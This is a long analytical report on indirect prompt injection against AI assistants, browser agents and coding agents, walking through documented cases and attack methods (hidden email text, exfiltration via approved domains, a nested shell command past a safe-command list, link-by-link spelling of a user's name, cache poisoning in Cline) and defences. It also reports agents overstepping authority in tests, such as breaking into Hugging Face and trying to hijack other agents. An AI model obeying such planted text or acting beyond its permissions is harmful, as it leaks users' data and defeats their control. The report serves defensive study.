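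The Slack attack was less dangerous than EchoLeak because the attacker needed an account in the workspace. PromptArmor warned that this protection might not last, because Slack AI had also begun to read files on 14 August 2024. If an employee downloaded a PDF with hidden instructions and uploaded it to Slack, the attacker would need no account. PromptArmor considered this very likely to work but had finished its tests before the change.

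Outsiders could send instructions to Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, through its customers' web forms. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that companies use these forms to collect details from people such as conference attendees. The form's description box accepted up to 42,000 characters, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, which leaves plenty of room for instructions. The instructions stayed in the customer database with the rest of the enquiry until an employee asked the AI about it. Although Agentforce is a platform for building agents, the employee's question triggered the attack, as with an embedded feature.

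The data could leave because Salesforce's list of approved domains included one whose registration had expired, so an attacker could have taken it over. Salesforce secured the domain again and restricted Agentforce's output to trusted addresses. Superhuman's list allowed pictures from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, so a request for a "picture" there could submit data to an attacker's form.

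EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ForcedLeak and the Superhuman attack all got data out through an approved domain. Lists of approved domains are still worth having, because without them an attacker could send data to any server. But whoever maintains the list has to know what every service on each domain will do with a request, and has to notice if somebody else acquires a domain.

Data theft can be even harder to spot when the AI provider's computers send the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. OpenAI's computers sent the data out, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the paper does not treat the demonstration as evidence of real victims.

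### Old permissions and new searches

The data an attacker can steal through a workplace assistant depends on what the employee can open, which is often more than she needs. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who changes departments but keeps access to her old department's files. Copilot inherits this access and can include the files in its answers.

Before the company installed the assistant, the leftover access might have done little harm. The employee had no reason to look for the files and may not have known they existed. An outsider could email her but could not search the files. A company could have thousands of folders with careless permissions and no incidents, because finding anything useful took time and some idea of where to look.

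RAG removes that obstacle. Each time the employee asks a question, the software searches everything she can open, and can find a file by its subject even if she doesn't know its name. A question about pay might bring up an old salary spreadsheet from a folder that the human resources department forgot to restrict. This is a problem even without an attacker, because the employee may read her colleagues' salaries. If a hostile email comes up in the same search, the salaries can also leave the company.

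How much of this excess access an attacker can exploit depends on who chooses the search. In EchoLeak, the attacker could take only what was already in Copilot's context, so a forgotten spreadsheet was safe until the employee asked something related to it. In the 2024 attack and SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions started the search, so the attacker could ask directly for salaries or acquisition plans without waiting for a related question. Varonis concludes that the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access". Its demonstration took only an email title, so this conclusion rests on what Copilot can search rather than what the researchers extracted. It still seems reasonable, since the same instruction could have named a different target.

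Organisations can reduce the risk by removing old access permissions and marking sensitive files so that Copilot leaves them out. In one of Microsoft's examples, a finance director asks for a summary of all quarterly reports and the software blocks the confidential board documents. Microsoft also advises organisations to trust AI only with "information you could afford to expose". This is a strict standard for a product that companies buy to search their internal records, because few would willingly expose all their email.

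Removing unnecessary file access helps least with employees who need the most valuable data. A finance director needs the board papers, so an administrator can't take away her access, and she also receives email from strangers. The company can keep the papers out of Copilot, but then Copilot can't help with a large part of her job. The choice is easier for most other employees, because removing access to files they never use doesn't affect their work.

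### When no data leaves

The Gmail demonstration showed a different kind of harm, in which Gemini misleads the user but sends nothing to the attacker. A researcher reported it to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems. The attacker hides text in an email by making it white or setting its font size to zero. When the recipient asks Gemini for a summary, the model adds a warning that her password has been compromised and gives her a phone number to call.

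Figueroa rates the risk as moderate because the attack works only if the recipient asks for the summary, believes the warning and makes the call. If the recipient then reads out a password, data leaves the organisation through that person rather than through the software, so no filter on links or pictures could prevent it.

The false device notice in the ChatGPT demonstration worked in much the same way, but the victim had to visit the attacker's page. Here the attacker needs only an email address and can send the message to thousands of people at once. Figueroa adds that newsletters and automated support messages could carry the hidden text if an attacker took over the account that sends them. TechBriefly (2025) reports that Google was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*,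 written for Google in April, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

An injection could also make the model give the wrong deadline, leave a price increase out of a contract summary, or make a job applicant or a supplier's bid look better than it is. This would be less suspicious than a warning with a phone number, because the employee would get the kind of answer she asked for, with nothing in it to click or call. It is also technically easier than stealing data, because the attacker only has to change what the model writes and does not have to get any data out.

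A user could check the sources that the assistant cites, but an attack can affect the citations too. When PromptArmor stole the key, Slack AI cited the employee's private channel and not the attacker's message. In a second test, where the answer contained a link to a fake login page, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. A document may therefore have influenced an answer even if the assistant doesn't cite it.

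Blocking data leaks does not stop a manipulated input from causing false answers. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison approves of it because ordinary code enforces the limits, but he quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in a web page or uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. Similarly, Salesforce's patch stops Agentforce from sending answers to untrusted addresses, but an answer can still misinform the employee who asked for it.

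False answers are probably also underreported. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. It points out that developers put text into a model's input to influence the output, and that this influence often does the user no harm. The rule is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it gives researchers less reason to look for false answers, which may not qualify as vulnerabilities. False answers are also harder to prove than theft. Researchers can show stolen data on their own server, whereas a misleading summary can look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

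The Copilot for Word attack can spread false information without any data leaving the company. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that an employee might later use as a source. When she asks Copilot to draft a new document from it, Copilot may follow the instructions and change the draft, and may also copy them, still hidden, into the new document. If a colleague then uses her document as a source, the same thing can happen again, even if the original document is gone. Willison reports that Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published it in July 2026, and that no available measure covered the whole class of attack. Filtering email from outside the company would not stop the later copies, because by then the hidden instructions are in documents that its own employees wrote.

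## What harm can a manipulated input do in an AI agent?

Other programs carry out an AI agent's output, so an attacker who controls that output can do whatever the agent's tools allow, under the user's name and often before the user has read anything. Copilot could not send email, so the EchoLeak attack had to hide stolen data in an image's web address. An agent with an email tool could have emailed the data directly.

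### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug described in the newest report on her project.

1. The software builds the first context from the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools, any saved memories or instruction files, and her request.
2. The model plans and generates an action, such as a call to the tool that opens bug reports.
3. An ordinary program carries out the call.
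4. The software adds the result, in this case the text of the report, to the context.
5. The model generates the next action from the longer context. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model stops and writes an account of what the agent did.

Hostile text usually enters at step 4, because strangers can write bug reports, emails and web pages. It can also be present from step 1 if an outsider wrote a memory, an instruction file or a tool description. It takes effect when the model generates an action, at steps 2 and 5, and the damage follows when the program carries out that action at step 3. The agent's final report can also be false, so the programmer may read that the agent fixed the bug and did nothing else.

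Wen and colleagues distinguish between injections that change which tools the agent calls and injections that change the values it passes to the right tools. If the task is to pay an invoice, the planted text might make the agent send an extra payment to the attacker, or send the expected payment to the wrong account. The wrong account number is harder to spot because the list of actions looks as it should.

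### Why one line can change every later step

Malicious text stays in the agent's context, so even if it doesn't affect the second action, it may affect the third or the tenth. The 60.53% success rate that Wen and colleagues measured was for four-round tasks in which the text arrived in the first round. When it arrived in the first round of shorter tasks, the rate was 40.26% for three rounds and 15.87% for two. Attacks whose text arrived in the last round never succeeded. The tasks also differed in ways other than length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length, but they are consistent with each further round giving the attack another chance.

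Because an agent acts in a series of steps, an attacker can also split a forbidden action into permitted ones. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude, which had memories of the user's earlier conversations and a tool for opening web pages. Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or that appeared in search results or on a page already opened, so planted text could not make Claude invent an address containing the user's name.

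Paul built a site that asked AI assistants to identify their user and offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another set of letter links. Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links, and Paul could read it from the sequence of requests. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. The rule on which links Claude's tool could follow allowed every request, and Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

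During a very long task, the agent's context can fill up. The agent then summarises the work so far and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The model may leave a hostile line out of the summary or copy it in. OpenAI found that a model in training had added invented instructions to one of these summaries, including a statement that it did not answer to corporations or governments. No attacker was involved, OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, and the text did not appear in a later summary. But the case shows that a summary can contain instructions that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

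### Acting in the user's accounts

A browser agent works inside a browser where the user is already logged in to her email, shops and bank. Browsers normally keep these sites apart through the "same-origin policy", which stops a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another. An agent that can read and click on every page undoes this separation, because text on one site can make the agent act on another.

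In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They made a page that embedded a second site and contained instructions to include that site's content in any summary and type the summary into a form that submitted itself. When the user of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas asked for a summary, the agent sent the second site's content to the attacker. The attack works only if the second site allows other pages to display it and the browser's cookie settings keep the user logged in there.

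Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for this attack, though the researchers did not carry it out on them. OpenAI declined their report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer because they gave their agents less access, which also made the agents less useful.

The security company Zenity showed what an attacker could do with this access, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Its researchers planted one comment under a post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in the post, the comment sent the agent to a page with further instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser, read her contact list and sent everyone on it a phishing message from her account.

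Zenity attacked Claude's Chrome extension with invisible text in an email. After the agent was asked to summarise recent mail, the attacker's code copied the inbox and shared every file in the user's Google Drive. The researchers also took over Slack and X accounts by starting a login or password reset and having the agent watch the user's email for the verification code. The emailed codes did not protect these accounts because the agent could read them.

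Zenity reported these attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026, and both still worked when SecurityWeek covered them. OpenAI acknowledged the report, while Anthropic classified the one it received as "informative". The attack on Atlas has no simple patch because it uses the browser's ability to read a page and then act on other sites, which is what people want from such a browser.

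Companies can sometimes block a particular attack. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* describes how Zenity steered Perplexity's Comet agent into a user's unlocked password manager, where it could search for passwords or change the master password. Perplexity added fixed limits on what the agent could open, and Zenity had confirmed by 13 February 2026 that the attacks no longer worked.

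Zenity presented its findings on five browsers at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists an email, a calendar invitation and a link under a social media post as entry points. The OECD's incident monitor recorded the findings as *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026). Its AI-generated summary describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". That wording is misleading because SecurityWeek describes only demonstrations, and counting such entries as attacks would overestimate the number of victims.

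In a simpler case that Willison discussed in June 2026, attackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, which could take people through account recovery. They asked it to link somebody else's account to a new email address and offered to supply the code sent to that address. Willison doubts that this counts as prompt injection, since the attackers barely had to manipulate anything. But it is a clear example of a confused deputy, because the assistant used its power to change an account's email address for someone who had no right to ask.

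Criminals also appear to be trying to make agents pay them directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The pages alone don't show that any agent did so.

### Theft from private repositories

Many agents connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches a company's code on GitHub, to any compatible agent.

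Anyone can usually report a problem with a public code repository on GitHub by opening an "issue", while only invited people can see a private repository. If an agent has permission to read both, a stranger's issue can end up in the same context as code that the stranger can't see. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* describes a case from Cisco's research in which hidden instructions in a malicious issue took control of an agent through a GitHub MCP server and made it send out data from private repositories. The article doesn't mention a victim.

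The Slack AI attack relied on the same mixture of public and private text, but an employee had to click a link to leak the key. An agent that can write to places outsiders can see, or contact outside servers, can leak private data without anyone clicking a link.

An agent that can send data only to approved domains may still leak it if an attacker can receive data through one of them. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, could by default contact only a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's own service. PromptArmor planted instructions containing an attacker's access key for that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

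Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a different security gap, which Willison described in May 2026. The agent could send email without approval only to its own user, but those messages could include images from outside servers. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can create download links that work without a login, and an injected agent could put these links into the image addresses. When the user opened the message, the attacker would receive the links and could download the files. This could expose whole documents, whereas SearchLeak exposed an email's title.

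### Running code on the user's machine

Coding agents need to run commands to install software and test their changes. This ability also makes them attractive to attackers, because a command can read any file its user can read, delete it, send it elsewhere or install a program that keeps running after the agent has finished.

Many products therefore require approval before running a command, unless the command is classed as safe. PromptArmor found a way around this in Cortex, an agent from the data company Snowflake, as Willison explained in March 2026. A user asked Cortex to review a GitHub repository with an injection at the end of its README, the file that introduces a project.

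The injected instructions made Cortex run `cat`, a command that displays text and was on the list of safe commands. The shell, the program that runs commands, lets a user put another command inside a `cat` command and display its output. The inner command downloaded and ran the attacker's program. Cortex checked only the outer command, so neither command needed a person's approval.

This was a demonstration, and Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison distrusts such lists because there are many ways to hide one shell command inside another. He prefers to assume that an agent's commands can do anything the program running them can do. This seems the right assumption for estimating the harm an injection could cause, regardless of the product's approval screen.

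### One issue title and 4,000 downloads

An attack on a developer can spread to everyone who installs the developer's software. This probably happened in February 2026 to Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Unlike most cases in this section, the incident affected real users.

Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* describes a flaw in an agent that Cline's maintainers set up on 21 December 2025 to answer new issues on their GitHub repository. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, and could run commands. The software inserted each issue's title directly into the prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and asked the agent to install a "helper tool" before continuing. The tool's installer ran a script of his choosing, which the model had no chance to inspect first. This worked every time he tried it in his own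 copy of the repository.

Besides stealing an Anthropic key, an attacker could reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, even though the agent had no access to them. The issue agent shared GitHub's cache, a store of files that automated jobs can reuse instead of downloading again, with the job that published Cline's test versions every night. An attacker's script could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, so that GitHub deleted the older files, and then put altered files in their place. The nightly job would load these at about 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials, which also worked for normal releases.

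Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several times to reach Cline, without a useful reply. He published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript software. On 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously to say they had working credentials, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials.

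On 17 February somebody used the remaining credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the only change was a line that also installed OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent. The release was available for roughly eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) bases its figure on about 4,000 downloads, which may not have been to 4,000 different machines. People who updated a tool they trusted also got a second agent they had not asked for, which had full access to their system.

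The evidence that injection caused the theft is good but indirect. Khan found failed nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February with the distinctive traces of a cache attack. He thought the issue agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used the same injection to steal the credentials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the flaw.

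Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, but the same line in the installer could have done more damage by fetching a program that stole passwords. Users were affected by installing an update, not by giving an agent a hostile document, so checking what their own agents read would not have helped them.

### Instructions passed from one agent to another

In a second version of Zenity's attack on Atlas, the agent went to Amazon, filled a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button. SecurityWeek reports that Atlas instead sent Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, a request to place the order.

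OpenAI's restriction applied to a button and did not limit what Rufus could do. Amazon received an order from a logged-in customer's account. Each company could reasonably claim that its product had worked as designed, but the customer would still have paid for goods sent to a stranger.

Organisations could create the same problem with their own agents. Help Net Security gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker compromises a research agent, which then includes hidden instructions in its report. A finance agent reads the report and makes trades that nobody intended. The finance agent reads whatever the research agent passes on, but an administrator might think it safe if it never opens outside web pages itself.

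Text from another model may be especially persuasive if it looks like the agent's own reasoning. Willison describes a test in which researchers had one model reason about sending a file to an outside server, saved that reasoning in the encrypted form that AI companies return to their customers, and gave it to another model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that imitated reasoning makes an injection stronger. The attacks no longer worked after the researchers reported them to the companies.

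Attackers have also begun to use agents to carry out prompt injection against other agents. Datadog's *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* covers hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked open-source projects in late February 2026. In one attack, it put an injection for a Claude-based agent in a GitHub issue, much as in the Cline case. An attacker who automates this can target many projects with little effort.

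An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. This is a different problem from injection, but the two can occur together. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that month, which Willison summarises, an agent pursuing its assigned task tried unsuccessfully to take over other people's coding agents by hiding an injection in an issue.

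### What remains after the task

Ending a task clears the context, but an injection can survive in anything that the software loads into the next one.

A manipulated input can plant false entries in an agent's memory, as it can in a chatbot's, but the danger is greater in an agent because a false entry can change what it does as well as what it recommends. Chu reports that an attack called MINJA planted entries in agents' memories with a success rate of 98.2%, using only ordinary queries and without permission to edit the memory. That figure measures how often the planting worked, not how often the entry later led to a harmful action. Other research in Chu's survey found that planted entries can redirect an agent's choice of actions in later tasks.

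Files can do the same. Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which programmers write standing instructions for a project. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security found a malicious one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which let an attacker use an account without a password. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

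The company did not find out how the file got there. It suspects that a website put it there, since browsers can save some files to Downloads without asking. The researchers reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and with Claude Code, and argued that neither company had anything to patch, because the agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md. As long as the file stays in that folder, every agent that starts work there may read it. Forever Security therefore advises people not to start agents there. It also advises them to check their agents' settings for changed network addresses, which could keep sending data to an attacker after they delete the file.

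Tool descriptions are a third place to hide instructions. An MCP server supplies a short text explaining what each tool does, and the software puts this text into the context before the agent acts. In an attack called tool poisoning, whoever runs the server adds hidden instructions to the description. Chu warns that an agent can't distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. The attack can work without the agent calling the poisoned tool, because the description is already in the context.

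A malicious tool can also do harm without prompt injection. Help Net Security mentions a fake email package that secretly sent the attacker a copy of every outgoing message. Even if the model chose the right tool and wrote the right email, the message would still leak.

Researchers have little data on how often delayed attacks work. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting from one session to the next. Most tests begin with a clean memory and end when the task does, so an instruction that takes effect three weeks later would look like a failed attack.

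### Steering an agent without breaking any rule

In all these cases, the user could recognise the agent's action as wrong if she saw it. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious harm. They tested whether a company could make proactive agents, which offer suggestions and help without being asked, promote its product.

The company in the experiment could only write text that the agent would read alongside the product. It could not change the product's public description, see the user's private information or give the agent new permissions. It didn't know who the user was, so it wrote only general directions to keep the product in focus, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with using it. The agent could fill in the details from the user's notes or history, which it had legitimate access to.

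The researchers created 36 families of tasks, covering areas such as shopping, travel and software. They used 12 to develop the experiment and the other 24 for the test. Each family had two invented users and three versions, in which the promoted product was better than its rivals, roughly as good, or worse and poorer value. The 24 test families gave 144 cases for each condition. Every case offered three products, and the promoted one always met the user's basic requirements. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models took turns as the user. The assistant could make one recommendation before the simulated user decided.

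They ran the cases in three existing test environments for proactive agents, once with neutral text from the company and once with the injection. The table gives averages across the six simulated users.

| Environment | Agent recommended the product, neutral → injected | User chose the product, neutral → injected |
|---|---|---|
| **PARE** | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% |
| **TGL** | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% |
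| **ProPerSim** | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% |

The injection increased the product's share in all 18 combinations of environment and user model, by an average of 77.4 percentage points in PARE, 47.0 in TGL and 33.7 in ProPerSim.

Connecting the product to the user personally mattered most. With GPT-5 as both assistant and user in PARE, directions that only kept the product in focus raised the share of users who chose it from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding a direction to make the personal connection raised the share to 79.9%, and adding offers of help as well raised it to 88.2%. Without the personal connection, offers of help did not raise the share. The agent recommended the product in 97.9% of those cases, but only 34.0% of the users chose it.

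The length of the sales pitch did not explain the result. The researchers showed 43 matched pairs of recommendations from PARE to simulated users again. Users accepted 55.8% of the recommendations without a personal connection, and 60.5% after the researchers expanded them to about 970 words. They accepted 90.7% of the personalised ones, which averaged 338 words. When the researchers changed the product's configuration so that it no longer suited the user, no simulated user accepted it, however long the text was.

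The largest gains probably overstate the effect on a good assistant. In PARE and TGL, the agent almost never used the user's private information to support the product under neutral conditions, so the injection made it better at personalising as well as biased. In ProPerSim, the agent already received the user's history and used it without prompting, and the gain was still large, at about 34 points. That result seems the better guide to products that already personalise their advice.

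Wang and colleagues also tried conversations of up to five exchanges, in which the agent promoted goals such as attending an event or taking on unpaid work. The share of users who fully agreed rose from 8% to 24%, but with only 25 tasks this means six users instead of two. The effect on the agent was clearer, as it supported the company's goal at some point in 92% of the attacked conversations, compared with 32% of the others. It sometimes adapted its argument when the user objected.

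All the users were models, so the percentages don't measure how often people would agree. The researchers also didn't test defences or estimate how often such text would get past them. But the businesses that Microsoft caught planting messages in chatbots' memories wanted much the same result, and a proactive agent would give them more opportunities. The user might see only accurate facts, a plausible reason why the product suits her, and a request for approval. If she says yes, the purchase will be recorded as one she approved.

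## How does exposure grow with autonomy and tool access?

An agent does more than a chatbot before a person steps in, and its actions can have larger effects. An organisation can change either of these without changing the other, although people often call both "autonomy".

Suppose a research agent reads through a public archive and writes a report. Its autonomy is high because nobody makes a decision between the request and the report, but its only tool reads documents from the archive. A payment assistant can move the company's money, but it has less autonomy because an employee has to approve every transfer. A successful injection puts a false paragraph in the research agent's report. In the payment assistant, it produces a request to pay the wrong account, which goes through only if the employee approves it.

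Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly separate autonomy from tool access in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, while "agency" depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

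### The chance that at least one attack works

An injection succeeds only if the system reads hostile text and the text works. Suppose a system reads *n* items, such as emails, web pages or invoices. A share *q* of them is hostile, and each hostile item has a probability *p* of making the model do what the attacker wants. Any one item then leads to a successful attack with probability *qp*. If the items are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *qp*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

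*P* = 1 − (1 − *qp*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *p* is 5%, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.1% over 200 items, roughly what an employee might paste into a chatbot over some months. For an agent that reads 20,000 items, it is about 9.5%. The agent's risk is higher only because it reads 100 times as many items; the model is equally vulnerable and attackers are equally active in both cases. These values of *q* and *p* are only for illustration, since real ones vary greatly with the system and the attacker.

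While the chance that at least one attack has worked is small, it is close to *nqp*, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of items read. It reaches 50% at about 139,000 items. A company reaches that number much sooner than any one of its employees. If 1,000 employees each have an assistant that reads 200 emails, together the assistants read 200,000 items, and the chance is 63%.

The same arithmetic applies to filters that are sold as catching most attacks. A filter that stopped 95% of them would reduce the 9.5% to about 0.5%, but the company would lose that gain if it let its agents read 20 times as much. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products marketed with such figures, because 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

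### Attackers who repeat themselves or adapt

The formula assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is doubtful when an attacker sends the same text many times to systems that use the same model.

In the extreme case, a text works either on every copy of the system or on none. Among 200,000 items, we would expect 20 hostile ones. If all 20 contain the same text, and that text has a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 5%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. But if the text works, it works 20 times. The average number of successes, *nqp*, is one in both cases because it does not depend on independence. The company can therefore expect fewer but much larger incidents.

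Attackers can raise *p* by adapting the attack. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may warn defenders early. Defenders get no such warning if the attacker practises elsewhere, as Adnan Khan did when he tested his issue title on his own copy of Cline's repository. If practice raised *p* from 5% to 90%, the chance of at least one successful attack across 20,000 items would rise from 9.5% to 83%.

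The value of *q* also varies from person to person. An attacker who wants money will write to the finance department, so an average across all company email understates the danger there. And *p* may be higher in an agent than in a chatbot, because the same text can influence many actions. The formula is therefore useful for comparing deployments, but it does not reliably predict what a determined attacker will achieve against one of them.

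### From a successful attack to a loss

Exposure also depends on what a successful attack costs and whether anything stops it in time. Let *d* be the chance that a person or a piece of ordinary code stops the manipulated action before it takes effect, and *C* the average cost if nothing does. The expected harm is then

*H* = *n* × *q* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *C*

Suppose a false paragraph in a report costs £500 to find and correct, a misdirected payment costs £50,000, and nobody checks anything, so *d* is zero. With the same *q* and *p* as before, the expected harm is:

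| | 200 items read | 20,000 items read |
|---|---|---|
| **False paragraph (£500)** | £0.50 | £50 |
| **Misdirected payment (£50,000)** | £50 | £5,000 |

A research agent that reads 20,000 documents and a payment assistant that reads 200 invoices have the same expected harm, £50. If an employee approves the assistant's transfers and catches half of the bad ones, its expected harm falls to £25. An agent that reads 20,000 items and can pay without approval has an expected harm of £5,000, because the increases in items read and possible loss multiply. A small firm that could not survive losing £50,000 should worry more about the payment assistant than the research agent, even though their expected harm in the table is the same.

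A more autonomous system usually reads more between human decisions (a higher *n*) and has fewer people in a position to stop it (a lower *d*). More tools mainly raise *C*, but a tool that opens web pages or outside email also brings in more hostile text.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. This depends on the agent's tools and on where in the process somebody has to approve its work. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If an employee must approve each reply, the agent can't send replies on its own. However, it can still read sensitive records, and the approval step doesn't block any other route by which those records could leave.

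### Tools that are harmless on their own

Willison warns that an attacker can easily steal data from a system with all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. External communication covers much more than sending messages. The Copilot attacks, for example, used image addresses.

Consider an office assistant with up to four tools. Assume that the company's files contain nothing written by outsiders.

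| Tool | Brings in strangers' text? | Reads private data? | Can send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search company files** | No | Yes | No |
| **Open a web page** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Read the inbox** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Send email** | No | No | Yes |

No tool has all three capabilities. An assistant that can only search the files never meets an attacker's text, and one that can only open web pages has no company data to give away. With both tools, it can lose the files to any page it opens:

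1. An employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's website.
2. The assistant opens a page on which somebody has hidden an instruction to look up the company's passwords and then open a certain address with the passwords at the end.
3. The assistant searches the company's files and finds them.
4. It requests the address, and the attacker reads the passwords in the server's log.

Reading the inbox is dangerous in the same way when combined with either sending email or opening web pages. Three of the six possible pairs are therefore dangerous, and any three of the four tools complete the trifecta.

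Willison describes how PromptArmor demonstrated the risk of combining access to files and web pages in Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The researchers hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that looked like a programming guide. The instructions made Gemini collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then use a second agent, which controlled a browser, to send them to a malicious site.

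A company that reviews each new tool separately can miss this danger, because it comes from the combination of tools. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, and adding one more tool creates another 20. When one software maker supplies the whole combination, it can usually fix a leak by blocking the route through which data leaves, as most of the companies in Willison's long list of cases did. But the Model Context Protocol encourages users to connect tools from different makers, and then no single maker is responsible for the result. A single server can also provide a dangerous combination. The official GitHub server could read strangers' issues and private repositories, and it could also open "pull requests", proposals to change code that could make the private data public.

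### How much should an agent be able to do?

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until developers can detect injection reliably, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: untrustworthy input (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C). Changing state includes deleting a file or paying a bill, so the rule covers sabotage and fraud as well as the theft that concerns Willison.

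Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's private mail to an attacker. The developer can block the attack in three ways:

- Let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A.
- Run it in a test environment with no private data, which removes B.
- Let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which limits C.

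Each option has a drawback. An assistant that ignores unknown senders can't deal with new customers, a test environment is no use for real mail, and checking drafts takes time. The list of trusted senders also fails if an attacker takes over an account on it.

An agent may change configuration during a session. Meta suggests that it could start by browsing the web without access to private data, then switch once to internal systems with its outside communication disabled. Communication must be disabled at that point because the context may already contain hostile text that could cause the agent to send data out. Starting a new session does not help if the agent loads notes it saved while reading untrustworthy pages, so those notes also belong under A.

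The rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences, but an agent can satisfy it and still do harm. The research assistant in Meta's example has no private data, but it can fill in web forms and send requests to any address. An attacker could use an injection to make it post spam in its owner's name. Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

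In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, describes a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. It gives three causes. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the job does not need. Excessive permissions means that the account behind the tool has more rights than the tool needs, as when a tool for reading a database logs in with an account that can also delete records. Excessive autonomy means that the system takes high-impact actions without independent approval.

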